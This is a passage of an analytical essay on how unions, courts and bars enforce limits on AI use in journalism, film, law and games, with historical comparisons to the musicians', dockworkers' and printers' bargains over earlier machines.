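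The arbitrator rejected the defence and found that Politico had broken the contract with both products. Accepting it would have let a publisher escape its AI clause by giving a project to engineers and keeping editors away from it. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the summaries ran prominently on the homepage without human editing, and that nobody corrected their errors. Report Builder produced 500-word reports with "glaring errors" and no editorial review. In both cases Politico had given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain.

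The company announced Report Builder at least five months before the launch, so it could have given 60 days' notice without delaying the product, though bargaining might have taken longer.

### What 21 months of enforcement achieved

The arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, and the two sides then negotiated a remedy. In May 2026 they agreed that neither product would be available again. NewsGuild calls this "the most powerful outcome possible" and mentions no payment to the journalists.

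The remedy changed little for the live summaries because the convention and the debate were long over. Report Builder had been on the market for about 14 months. Politico presumably lost what it had spent on development and lawyers, and it suffered some embarrassment. Those losses are a real penalty when a product fails, but the owner of a tool that paid for itself within a year could have broken the clause, shut the tool down when ordered and still made a profit.

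The process took 21 months from the first grievance, including about 11 months to reach a hearing, four and a half to get a ruling and almost six to settle the remedy. Politico launched Report Builder five or six months after announcing it. At that pace, a company could launch three more tools before a union had resolved its grievance over the first.

After the ruling, Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision. They also said that in the past four months change had sped up beyond anything they had imagined, and that "we do not plan on being left behind" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). The chief executive of Politico's owner, Axel Springer, had already told staff that companies that failed to use AI extensively would disappear.

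Delay also makes the evidence outdated. According to NewsGuild, the arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match people for accuracy and reliability. That judgment was about products from 2024 and early 2025, so a publisher with a better tool could argue that the comparison no longer holds. The finding on notice should last longer, because launching a tool without notice breaks the clause even if the tool never makes a mistake.

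The ruling may not set the precedent NewsGuild expects for the whole American news industry, because arbitrators don't have to follow one another's rulings and other publishers' contracts have different wording. The case should still make a publisher's lawyers ask about notice before a launch. A second dispute at Politico would probably go faster, now that both sides know how an arbitrator reads the clause. A fixed timetable, like the one in the film actors' terms on synthetic performers, would help more.

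### The Fortnite complaint

A union can also file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board when an employer skips legally required bargaining. SAG-AFTRA did so on May 19, 2025 over the AI Darth Vader in Fortnite, whose voice imitated James Earl Jones. Jones had agreed to AI versions of the voice before his death, and his family supported the project.

In its statement, SAG-AFTRA welcomed new technology that lets audiences keep enjoying famous roles. It did not object to the replica itself, but said that other actors had previously done the work of matching Vader's "rhythm and tone" in games. The law firm Proskauer also described the dispute as being about process. Jones could consent to the use of his voice, but he could not bargain for the actors the replica replaced.

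The union seems to have withdrawn the charge before any ruling. Gaming Amigos reported the withdrawal based on posts on X, including one by a person known for leaking Fortnite news, and neither the union nor Epic Games had confirmed it. The report is plausible because the union had just won AI terms in its new video game contract, so it had less reason to spend years on a case about one character.

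Even if Epic had lost, the case might not have cost it much. The board can order an employer to bargain and to compensate workers for their losses, but it cannot impose fines.

In April 2026 Epic released a feature that lets creators of Fortnite worlds add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The technology behind the disputed Darth Vader character had become available in 11 months to outside creators, most of whom presumably have no contract with SAG-AFTRA.

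### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts can punish a lawyer much faster than an arbitrator can rule on a contract, because the judge who receives a false citation can act on it in the same case. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous case of this kind, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged more than 500 cases of AI-invented material in court filings around the world, many of them from people representing themselves.

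Courts have often fined lawyers thousands of dollars. In September 2025, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 fine for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. A federal judge in Alabama went further in July 2025, removing three lawyers from a case and referring them to the state bar. The judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not enough, because there were already so many earlier cases.

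State bars, which can suspend lawyers, have also begun to act. The State Bar of Arizona's *Generative AI may hallucinate citations, result in discipline* (2025) warned that the bar had already received several cases. California Courts' *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026) reports that two lawyers face formal charges over briefs with nonexistent or irrelevant citations, and that a third accepted conditions including a short suspension.

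As in the example of the hundred writers, such penalties deter cheating only if the chance of punishment times its size exceeds the gain. A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour saves $1,200 by skipping a four-hour check of an AI-drafted motion. If the tool invents one citation in every hundred, about 26% of motions with 30 citations contain at least one fake. If the court or the opposing lawyer spots the problem 65% of the time, the lawyer has about a 17% chance of being punished, so the penalty must exceed about $7,100 to deter.

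A $5,000 fine alone would fall short of $7,100. But the lawyer may also lose clients because of the publicity, and even a month's suspension would cost most full-time lawyers far more than $7,100.

### When must a lawyer report an opponent?

Courts are better placed than unions to detect misuse because lawyers have opponents who are paid to find fault with their work. But opponents don't always look for errors. In the California case with the 21 false quotations, the other side had not alerted the court to them, which was part of the reason the court declined to award that side its legal fees.

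According to *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026), the Virginia State Bar has drafted an opinion on whether the duties of competence and diligence require a lawyer to find misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court. The draft also covers when a lawyer must report the opponent for discipline. The bar's ethics committee invited comments until July 10, 2026.

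Virginia's existing conduct rules require a lawyer to report another lawyer when they have "reliable information" of a violation that raises a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty or fitness to practise. It is hard to decide which AI errors meet that test. One wrong page number almost certainly doesn't, but a brief full of invented cases probably does, especially if its author lies about where they came from.

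A broad duty to report would raise the chance of detection without adding inspectors. Lawyers could also use it against opponents who make minor mistakes, since they would gain from putting an opponent under investigation. Virginia forbids lawyers to threaten disciplinary charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil case, but a lawyer who sincerely believes a report is mandatory isn't making a threat. Clients would pay for the extra checking, though a careful lawyer already reads the cases the other side cites.

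All these penalties are for false statements, not for using AI. A lawyer who never checks anything but happens to file no false statements breaks the duty to verify without being detected. If better tools invented one citation in a thousand, only about 3% of the motions in the example would contain a fake, and the penalty needed to deter careless filing would rise from $7,100 to about $62,000. Careless filing would also do much less harm, so courts might reasonably accept more of it. But a profession that wanted its members to use AI less could not rely on this kind of enforcement, because it weakens as the tools improve.

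Doctors' use of AI is harder to police because no opposing side reads a patient's notes, and a wrong diagnosis may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Hidden use in film and television

In June 2025, New York magazine claimed in a headline that everyone in Hollywood was already using AI and hiding it. Such accounts are decent evidence that hidden use exists but not of how common it is, because they rely heavily on insiders, some of whom sell AI tools and benefit if buyers think their rivals are using them.

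Surveys can help with the second question because people answer anonymously. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) cites an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries in which 86% said they used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, and "creators" is a much broader group than film and television workers. The 86% may also include people who used AI openly and within the rules, such as screenwriters who had the studio's consent.

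Confirmed cases of AI use in film tend to involve pictures or sound. Viewers of the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* noticed odd-looking still images in 2024, and its directors confirmed that they had used AI for three of them. The use of AI to refine the actors' Hungarian in *The Brutalist* became widely known because the film's editor discussed it in an interview. AI use is harder to detect in a script, since several people may rewrite it before filming.

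A duty to disclose relies on the person who has the most to lose by disclosing. It can still be useful, because a writer or studio that conceals AI use has lied as well as broken a rule, and may face worse consequences if the truth comes out. But if buyers dislike AI and detection is poor, those who disclose their AI use lose work to those who conceal it.

Audits work better on companies than on individuals. A studio that uses AI at scale will have invoices, accounts and records of what its staff typed into the tools, as well as many employees who might disclose its use. An auditor with access to those records might establish that a department generated a draft two days before it hired a writer, but the records wouldn't show whether a writer had used AI through a private account at home.

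Programs that detect AI text can't give a union or studio all the information it needs to enforce the limits. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 scripts, and a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the 900 that people wrote. It flags 89 scripts, including nine written by people. At the false-alarm rate that Pangram's makers claim, one in 10,000, wrongly flagged scripts would be rare. But even a correct flag would show only that the text resembled AI output, not who produced it or whether the company had agreed, and the writers' contract depends on both. A writer who took the plot from a chatbot but wrote every line personally might not trigger the detector.

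In arbitration, the union normally has to prove that the employer broke the contract, and an employer that punishes a worker normally has to prove misconduct. An AI detector's score would be weak evidence for either. Politico's journalists could use published pages as evidence and query the product itself, but a writers' union that suspected a studio of generating a first draft with AI would need the studio's files or a witness.

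### Strikes

Unions usually can't strike to enforce a contract that is still running, even though a strike can hurt an employer far more than the loss of one product. Most American union contracts contain a no-strike clause, in which the union agrees not to strike while the contract lasts. In exchange, the employer agrees to let an arbitrator settle disputes. If workers strike anyway, the employer can generally dismiss them and sue the union for damages. Since *Boys Markets v. Retail Clerks* (1970), federal courts have also been able to order an end to a strike over a dispute that the contract sends to arbitration.

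An exception comes from *Mastro Plastics v. NLRB* (1956), in which the Supreme Court held that a general no-strike clause does not stop workers from striking over an employer's serious violations of labour law. Few unions would want to test whether launching an AI tool without bargaining is a serious enough violation, since members could lose their jobs if the union guessed wrong.

The exchange makes sense for both sides. An employer would offer less for a contract if workers could strike over every disagreement about it, and workers would lose more wages in a long strike than most single AI tools could cost them. But the union gives up strikes, its fastest sanction, in return for a process that took 21 months at Politico.

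Unions can still use publicity while a contract is in force. Politico's journalists started a petition and released a video before their hearing. Days after the ruling, the NewsGuild began a national campaign called News Not Slop, demanding that publishers use AI for "assistance, not for original work creation". A publisher whose subscribers pay for accuracy has more reason to fear that kind of attention than a hospital whose patients never see its software.

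Strikes matter most when a contract is up for negotiation. At the investigative news organisation ProPublica, where AI was one of the issues in the talks, staff authorised five days of strikes and had four left when Columbia Journalism Review reported on the dispute. Management had promised not to make digital replicas of employees' work but resisted broader guarantees, saying it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". The same uncertainty gives the union a reason to insist on a clause now, because once it signs a contract with a no-strike promise, it may have to wait years before it can strike over a tool that nobody foresaw.

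## What happened when unions limited earlier machines?

American unions bargained over machines long before generative AI, and some of those bargains are old enough to judge by their results. Unions of musicians, dockworkers and printers each used their power over a trade to limit a new technology, and later gave up the limit in return for something else. If their experience is a guide, limits on AI are more likely to delay it and win workers a share of the gains than to keep it out.

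| | Musicians | West Coast dockworkers | New York printers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the union limited | New recordings | Size of loads and crews, handling of cargo | Automated typesetting |
| Whom the limit bound | Nearly all US professional musicians | Shipping and dock companies on the coast | The city's main newspapers |
| How long it lasted | 27 months, 1942–44 | About 23 years for the load limit, 1937–60 | About nine years, 1965–74 |
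| What ended it | Record companies agreed to pay a fee | The union sold its rules | A newspaper could print without printers |
| What the union received | More than $4.5 million by 1947 | $29 million and a ban on layoffs | Job guarantees for 1,785 people |

### The musicians' recording ban

By 1942, records were replacing live bands on the radio and in bars. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of the union's members, according to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*. He responded by calling for musicians to stop making records.

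The ban would fail if companies could hire players outside the union, so Petrillo first brought more musicians into it. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) describes how the union took solo instrumentalists from a rival union and signed up the Boston Symphony, which had always stayed out. By August 1, 1942, when the ban began, the union controlled nearly every professional musician in the country. The Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act and lost because the courts treated the ban as a labour dispute.

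Few recordings got around the ban. British musicians blocked exports of records to the United States. Companies made a few "bootleg" discs under invented names such as Peter Piper. Singers went on recording without instruments until Petrillo warned the leading ones not to use voices to imitate an orchestra.

The record companies could wait, because they had stockpiled recordings and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway. But they were competing with one another. Decca settled in September 1943 and was soon recording almost all the new songs. RCA Victor and Columbia held out, while Petrillo rejected an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban. Then the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had recorded only for RCA Victor, signed with Decca. The two companies accepted the union's terms in November 1944, partly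 because they feared other artists would follow him.

About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay into a union fund, at rates from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one. Motion Picture Herald (1944) called this the first time an American company had paid a union a fee on each item it made. According to Leiter, the money paid for nearly 19,000 free performances and more than 450,000 one-off jobs, or roughly $10 a job. Congress outlawed such direct payments to unions in 1947. According to the Music Performance Trust Fund's own history (2022), the union struck again for 11 months in 1948 and won an independent trust, which still exists, to receive the money.

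The fee did very little to protect live music. The union had wanted to keep records off the radio but gave up that aim in the settlement. A station that replaced a band with a two-dollar record added five cents to the fund, and Leiter notes that record prices did not rise. By 1949, only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians steadily, and radio work declined further later. The "Tilly tax" that SAG-AFTRA considered would have been far stronger, since it equalled an actor's full pay.

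Recording musicians had given up 27 months of studio work, and the fees went mainly to other people. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner cites a hostile 1956 magazine article reporting that the fund had divided about $2 million among 179,000 people, or $11.60 each. Berliner also describes leakage in television, where Petrillo won a fee of 5% of a show's budget in 1951. By 1955, 80% of those shows were using recorded library music from overseas. Some players formed a breakaway union in 1958 and returned in 1961, when the federation agreed to give half the record money to the musicians who had made the records.

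### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast limited how employers could handle cargo, which gave employers less reason to buy new equipment. Under their rules, a crane could lift no more than 2,100 pounds of many goods at once. Dockworkers had to unload cargo that arrived on a pallet and stack it on another one. Each hatch had eight men assigned to the ship's hold, and four rested while the other four worked.

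The union lost work because of these limits. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) explains that high labour costs were sending coastal cargo to trucks and railways, and that the union knew the government might intervene and impose worse terms. In 1957 the union's leaders informally decided to let the employers buy out the rules.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change their methods and bring in machines. In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, which came to $29 million with the $1.5 million they had already contributed. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed fully registered dockworkers a minimum income if the new methods cut their hours, but not if trade slumped. The agreement also barred employers from laying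 off fully registered dockworkers because of automation.

Under this agreement, the union gave up its power to obstruct machines, and in return the employers promised jobs or income to the people already working there. If the two sides disagreed about how many workers a new method needed, the employers' number applied until an arbitrator ruled. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, a day's share of the annual payment.

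The number of dockworkers, clerks and foremen in the union fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The union and employers managed this largely by restricting recruitment. According to Keesling's figures, hours of work fell from 23.8 million in 1960 to 12.0 million in 1977, although cargo nearly tripled. Employers' labour costs per hour rose from $4.13 to $15.53 over the same period, while consumer prices about doubled. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that "no one has been laid off", as quoted by Air Freight News.

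The workers may still have settled for too little. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the industry's savings at about $200 million over the life of the agreement, so the fund gave workers roughly a seventh of that. The largest gains came in the late 1960s, when shipping containers spread. The 1966 renewal raised the fund to $34.5 million over five years and offered $13,000 to long-serving men who retired at 62 or later, but dropped the income guarantee.

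Containers then reduced the work so sharply that the dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974), they won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered workers. They also won a charge of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck down the charge within months.

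The new pay guarantee was still in the contract in 2025, as the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) confirms. In 2008 the union made a similar exchange and allowed employers to automate terminals in return for better benefits. (Dockworkers on the East Coast, in a different union, still have their ban on full automation.)

### The printers' agreement of 1974

New York's newspaper printers controlled the machines more directly. In 1965, after a long strike earlier in the decade, the papers bargained away their right to introduce new automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. When New York Post publisher Dorothy Schiff tried to install a typesetting computer, the printers' leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half the wages it would save. Schiff said the struggling paper couldn't afford that and gave up the computer, according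 to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The journalists' union was almost as worried as the publishers, because its members would also lose their jobs if the printers' demands closed a paper.

The printers' power depended on the papers needing them to publish. In May 1974 they struck the Daily News and found that it could print two million copies a day without them.

That July, the union accepted full automation. In exchange, the papers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 people, 810 of them at The New York Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times had 160 Linotypes, which cast lines of type from molten metal, and it produced its last edition with them on July 2, 1978.

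The printers won a surprising amount, given that their strike had failed to stop a newspaper two months earlier. The publishers presumably still wanted a peaceful changeover, and a promise that covers only current staff costs less as they retire. The publishers had not promised to hire new printers. The national printers' union, founded in 1852, dissolved at the end of 1986.

Lifetime guarantees can also end early. Detroit's newspapers made a similar promise in 1974, according to WSWS (1999). The CWA reported that after a bitter strike that began in 1995, a new contract offered $70,000 and several years of health care to about 90 printers who still had guarantees and agreed to retire early. Printers could refuse the offer and stay.

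### A limit that lasted

British musicians achieved much of what Petrillo had wanted. From the 1940s until the late 1980s, British radio stations could play commercial records for only a limited number of hours, known as "needle time". In the mid-1960s the BBC was allowed about five hours a day and paid musicians to perform much of its other music.

British record companies had a legal right to charge for broadcasts of their records, so they could ration those broadcasts, and the Musicians' Union pressed them to do so. Williamson shows in *The British Musicians' Union, Musical Labour and Copyright in the UK* that the two sides often campaigned together on copyright, the union to protect employment and the companies to make a profit. American record companies had no such right. Petrillo's union tried to make them restrict their discs to noncommercial use, but a court found the restriction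 unenforceable.

Needle time also covered almost all British radio, because the BBC ran all the legal stations in mainland Britain until 1973. The main exceptions were pirate stations such as Radio Caroline, which from 1964 broadcast records all day from ships off the coast. It took an act of Parliament in 1967 to suppress most of them. Needle time ended after Britain's competition regulator recommended abolishing it in 1988. During its roughly 40 years, it rationed recorded music but did not ban it.

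Staffing rules can also last a long time. Thirty years after the printers' deal, The New York Times (2004) announced a contract with its press operators that cut staffing by nearly half. A cut that large suggests the previous contract had kept far more people on the presses than the company thought it needed.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Typesetting machines were expensive and stood in the employers' buildings, so a contract with the employers was enough to control their use. AI is cheap and easy to hide, and workers can use it on their own. The printers' union was also protecting its members from a machine that few of them wanted, whereas many writers have chosen to use AI.

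The musicians' recording ban worked because record companies needed people to play new songs, and their stockpiled recordings could supply only old ones. An AI system trained on old recordings can generate new songs during a strike, which weakens the musicians' position in their current talks with the record companies.

Job guarantees are hard to give to people who have no regular employer. The New York papers knew which 1,785 people they had to keep, and the dock employers had a register of workers. A freelance illustrator with 30 clients a year has nobody who could promise a job for life. A fee like the musicians' would suit freelancers better because it doesn't depend on employment, but somebody has to count the uses. Record companies counted discs, and the union had the right to inspect their books. Counting the AI outputs that draw on one illustrator's work is much harder.

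AI is also changing faster than cargo handling did. The 1960 agreement let the dockworkers reopen most terms every year, but they could not renegotiate the terms on machines until 1966, when containers were about to transform the work. Hollywood's writers and actors, whose AI terms run until 2030, could likewise find those terms outdated before they can renegotiate them.

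## Do the agreements stop the race to adopt AI?

Union contracts have probably slowed the race to adopt AI among Hollywood studios that signed the same terms, but only on the tasks those terms cover. The contracts also protect some workers who would rather not use AI, without stopping colleagues who want to. Those not bound by the contracts have kept adopting AI much as they would have anyway.

### Do members hold back?

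Hardly any of the contracts or professional rules require members to avoid AI. Screenwriters may use it with the studio's consent, and lawyers may use it if they check the output. So how much members use AI wouldn't prove whether an agreement had worked.

*AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports the results of a Gotham Ghostwriters survey, conducted in the summer of 2025 (Publishers Weekly, 2025), that asked how often people used AI for writing, editing or research. Of the journalists, 44% said they used it at least sometimes, compared with 61% of all the writing professionals. Newsroom contracts may not explain this gap, because fiction authors, most of whom can't bargain collectively, reported slightly less use than journalists (42%), and copy editors, many of whom freelance, reported even less (33%). Dislike of AI, or reluctance to admit using it, could produce all these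 figures without any contract.

Among the journalists who used AI, 48% had it write text that they then edited, and 9% published its text without significant editing. These groups were about 21% and 4% of all the journalists surveyed.

Bernoff gives no separate figure for screenwriters because too few took part, and the other evidence about them is weak. Low writes in *Microdramas* that television writers reject AI on the record, but that the reality has become "a little more complicated". In December 2026 the makers of Screenburn, an AI screenwriting program, said that more than 600 writers had joined its trial. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, calls that "a mere pittance" next to the 21,000 members of the writers' guilds. Even if every user belonged to a guild, they would make up less than 3% of the membership. But Screenburn's figures don't count screenwriters who use ChatGPT at home.

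In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers said their offices used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 physicians in late 2024, and 66% said they used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. Both surveys are two years old, so current use is probably higher. Adoption rose steeply while the professions were writing their rules, but the surveys don't show whether lawyers checked AI's citations or doctors questioned its recommendations, which the rules are meant to address.

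To measure how much these rules limit the use of AI, a survey would have to ask people what they would do with AI without the rules, or compare workers under a contract with similar workers who have none.

Employers can also start a race among their own staff. In March 2026 Eric Nelson, vice president of local news at the newspaper chain McClatchy, presented an AI tool that rewrites reporters' articles. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, Nelson said that journalists who embraced the tool were "going to win" and that those who were "defiant" would fall behind. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), reporters at the Idaho Statesman, a McClatchy paper, worried that they would lose page views, which managers track, if they kept their names off the AI versions.

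In June the Idaho Statesman's union won a contract that bars McClatchy from forcing reporters to use AI or setting mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). The contract gives reporters who don't use AI some protection from managers, but less protection from competition with colleagues who choose to use it and attract more readers.

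### Do studios hold back alike?

Studios that signed the same contract face the same minimum price for replacing a writer's first draft with AI text, or an actor's performance with a replica. They all seem to be avoiding both uses. By 2025, the writers' guild had seen no evidence that any major studio was using AI to write scripts, and in 2026 studio sources still described the studios' use of synthetic performers as hypothetical.

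Studios differ widely in their use of AI for tasks the contracts leave open. Woodbridge and O'Hare place them on a scale from all-in adoption to explicit rejection. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library for the studio's own use. A private model like that would not trigger the notice requirement that writers won in 2026. Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and that this was ten times faster than using ordinary visual effects.

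Disney sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, then announced in December that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for video generation. The license excluded actors' faces and voices. The actors' consent rules may be one reason, although laws on the use of a person's likeness would also give Disney a reason to exclude them.

Janice Min, who runs the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler, thinks studios are "lying about how much they're using" AI, according to No Film School's *Hollywood's AI Secret Is Out, According to Janice Min*. Even if she is right, the studios may not have broken their contracts, because they are allowed to use AI for effects or budgets without telling the writers.

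These open tasks also account for most of a film's budget. On a $5 million film, the $126,899 minimum for an original screenplay is about 2.5% of the budget. A studio can therefore save more by using AI for effects, sets and shorter shoots than by using it to write scripts. The contracts have probably done more to shift studios' use of AI towards those costs than to slow adoption overall.

### Newspapers bargain one at a time

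American newspapers have no equivalent of the AMPTP, so a publisher that accepts strict AI terms cannot be sure its rivals will do the same. More than two dozen NewsGuild contracts contained AI language by September 2025, according to MediaPost's *Fair AI*, but each binds only the employer that signed it.

Their competitors are adopting AI quickly. Poynter reported that Gannett, another large newspaper chain, was counting on "AI-driven automation" to make it more efficient during a $100 million cost-cutting programme. Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to draft news stories. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that a Fortune editor produced more than 600 articles in eight months with AI.

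The New York Times's principles forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. Columbia Journalism Review found that managers resisted putting that rule into the union contract because they wanted flexibility as the technology changes. A company can rewrite its principles whenever a rival gains an advantage, but it would need the union's agreement to change the contract.

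### One AI tool, many contracts

McClatchy owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). Only some of the papers have union contracts, so it is possible to compare different AI terms under the same owner.

McClatchy calls its rewriting tool a "content scaling agent". It runs on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. An editor enters the web address of a published article and chooses up to five target audiences, and the tool produces versions of 200 to 1,500 words. It can also write video scripts and explainers designed to rank well on Google. The Miami Herald used it to turn a nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket's weighing scales into a 212-word summary.

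Staff at the Sacramento Bee learned about the tool in March 2026, when editors asked some of them to work on its output. A week later, 31 of the 35 members of the paper's union told management they would keep their bylines off the tool's stories, as their contract allowed. Mills Rodrigo (2026) explains in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that unions at several McClatchy papers also filed grievances because their contracts required advance notice of new technology, normally 30 days.

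The contracts affected how McClatchy labelled the AI versions. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union that spring, they carried the words "reporting by" and the original reporter's name. At the Bee, they carried an editor's name or a general staff label. Both papers still published them. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff that if reporters withheld their names, "We're going to do it anyway".

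The Idaho and Washington unions went further after a year of bargaining and a one-day strike. They weren't trying to keep AI out. Kristine Sherred, co-chair of the Washington guild, told NWPB (2026), "We can't stop AI from happening." McClatchy had resisted a clause requiring human review of everything that generative AI created, and wanted to limit it to content that AI had "substantially" created, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) reported that in the final contract, McClatchy agreed not to replace staff with AI or use AI to reduce their pay or hours. Union journalists must also directly oversee any AI that does their work, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026).

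| Papers | AI terms in the contract | What McClatchy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman and four Washington papers | No replacing staff, forcing them to use AI or impersonating them | Lay people off for other reasons |
| Sacramento Bee | No layoffs "directly" due to AI; advance notice; right to withhold bylines | Make cuts to which AI contributed indirectly |
| Miami Herald | Advance notice of major changes; control over bylines | Use AI to summarise stories, and change its AI policy |
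| Centre Daily Times, from August 2026 | Right to withhold bylines without a penalty | Publish the AI-assisted stories anyway |
| 13 papers without a union | None | Introduce AI without bargaining |

On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised staff at 17 publications, about 40% of its workers in the union, according to The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 22 union members despite having some of the strongest AI protections in the industry, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. The Miami Herald lost 20 union members and five managers. The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters a month after ratifying its first AI terms.

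The union counted only its own members, so its figures can't show whether staff at the 13 other papers fared better or worse.

### Did AI cause the McClatchy layoffs?

Even without AI, McClatchy had strong reasons to cut jobs. Management said in a memo that revenue from readers had fallen 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat, according to Patton (2026), in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*. In November, executives told staff that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%. Debt payments were also taking up much of the company's profits, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*.

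An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about "business performance in some areas", not AI. That person may have wanted to protect the company. McClatchy also told the Idaho union that the cuts were not due to an inability to pay wages. This is weak evidence against a financial explanation, because the company had a legal reason to choose its words carefully. Under a 1956 Supreme Court ruling, an employer that claims in bargaining that it cannot pay may have to show the union its accounts.

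The rewriting tool probably did not cause most of the cuts. It shortens existing articles or changes their angle, but it can't attend council meetings in Tacoma, where the company dismissed its city hall reporter. Management's wider plans for AI may still have made deep cuts easier to accept. In June, executives had warned reluctant journalists that their jobs would disappear unless they embraced AI-written articles, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frenemies?*.

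AI used by other companies may also have hurt the papers. The news industry blames AI answers in search engines for some of its lost traffic, because readers who get an answer from Google have less reason to click on an article. It's unclear how much of the 39% fall came from this. The unions couldn't have prevented that loss by bargaining with McClatchy, because Google made the decisions.

Eight weeks after the layoffs, McClatchy presented Project Catalyst, a plan to rebuild the company around AI. The chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, said it would automate "non-core as well as core functions" and "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". The company is launching four websites about subjects such as true crime and college sport, and its new lifestyle sites carry AI-generated articles. Originality.ai, which makes AI detection software, estimated that AI may have written as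 much as 20% of the articles in McClatchy's papers in recent months, though such software is imprecise.

Bryan Clark, a Statesman columnist who lost his job, said that using AI to make up for the missing journalists would clearly violate the contract, and that the union would take the matter to arbitration. The union could have a good case if AI articles about Boise began to replace the ones reporters used to write. The new websites would be harder to challenge, because an AI article about a murder in another state doesn't replace a Boise reporter, even if the company is shifting money from reporters to AI articles. An arbitrator did reject Politico's claim that an AI product was outside the newsroom, but Politico sold that product under its own name and built it on its journalists' archive.

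McClatchy's promise not to replace reporters with AI gives them little protection if the company stops covering the subjects they report on. A minimum number of reporters at each paper, like a hospital's staffing ratio, would have applied whatever the reason for the cuts. But a publisher with falling revenue and large debts would have resisted such a clause, and might have closed a paper rather than comply.

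### How much work lies outside?

Nobody publishes reliable figures for coverage in film, games, audiobooks or news to compare with a threshold such as the 60% in the invented example of the writers. The available numbers are only rough.

- **Film and television:** The signatories of the writers' contract compete for attention with companies and individuals who never signed. In July 2025 YouTube accounted for 13.4% of viewing on American television sets, according to the ratings firm Nielsen, compared with 8.8% for Netflix.
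- **Games:** In a 2024 survey of developers cited by Kyi and colleagues, half worked at studios that used generative AI. Only 23% belonged to a union or said that colleagues had discussed forming one, so union coverage must have been lower than that.
- **Audiobooks:** By May 2024 Audible was selling more than 40,000 titles read by its AI "Virtual Voice", Bloomberg reported. Many of their authors publish their own books and might never have paid a narrator.
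- **News:** The two dozen NewsGuild contracts with AI language in 2025 covered a small part of an industry with thousands of publications.

Some of the outsiders are growing, and the studios could learn from them how to use AI. Microdramas are shows in episodes of a minute or two, made for phones on very small budgets. Five companies that make them took part in the Screenburn trial. Low calls the format the writers' "AI canary in the coal mine". SAG-AFTRA introduced a contract for microdramas in October 2025, so it can recruit some of their producers as signatories. The union will have more trouble with companies whose shows need no actors, because it represents no workers there who could strike.

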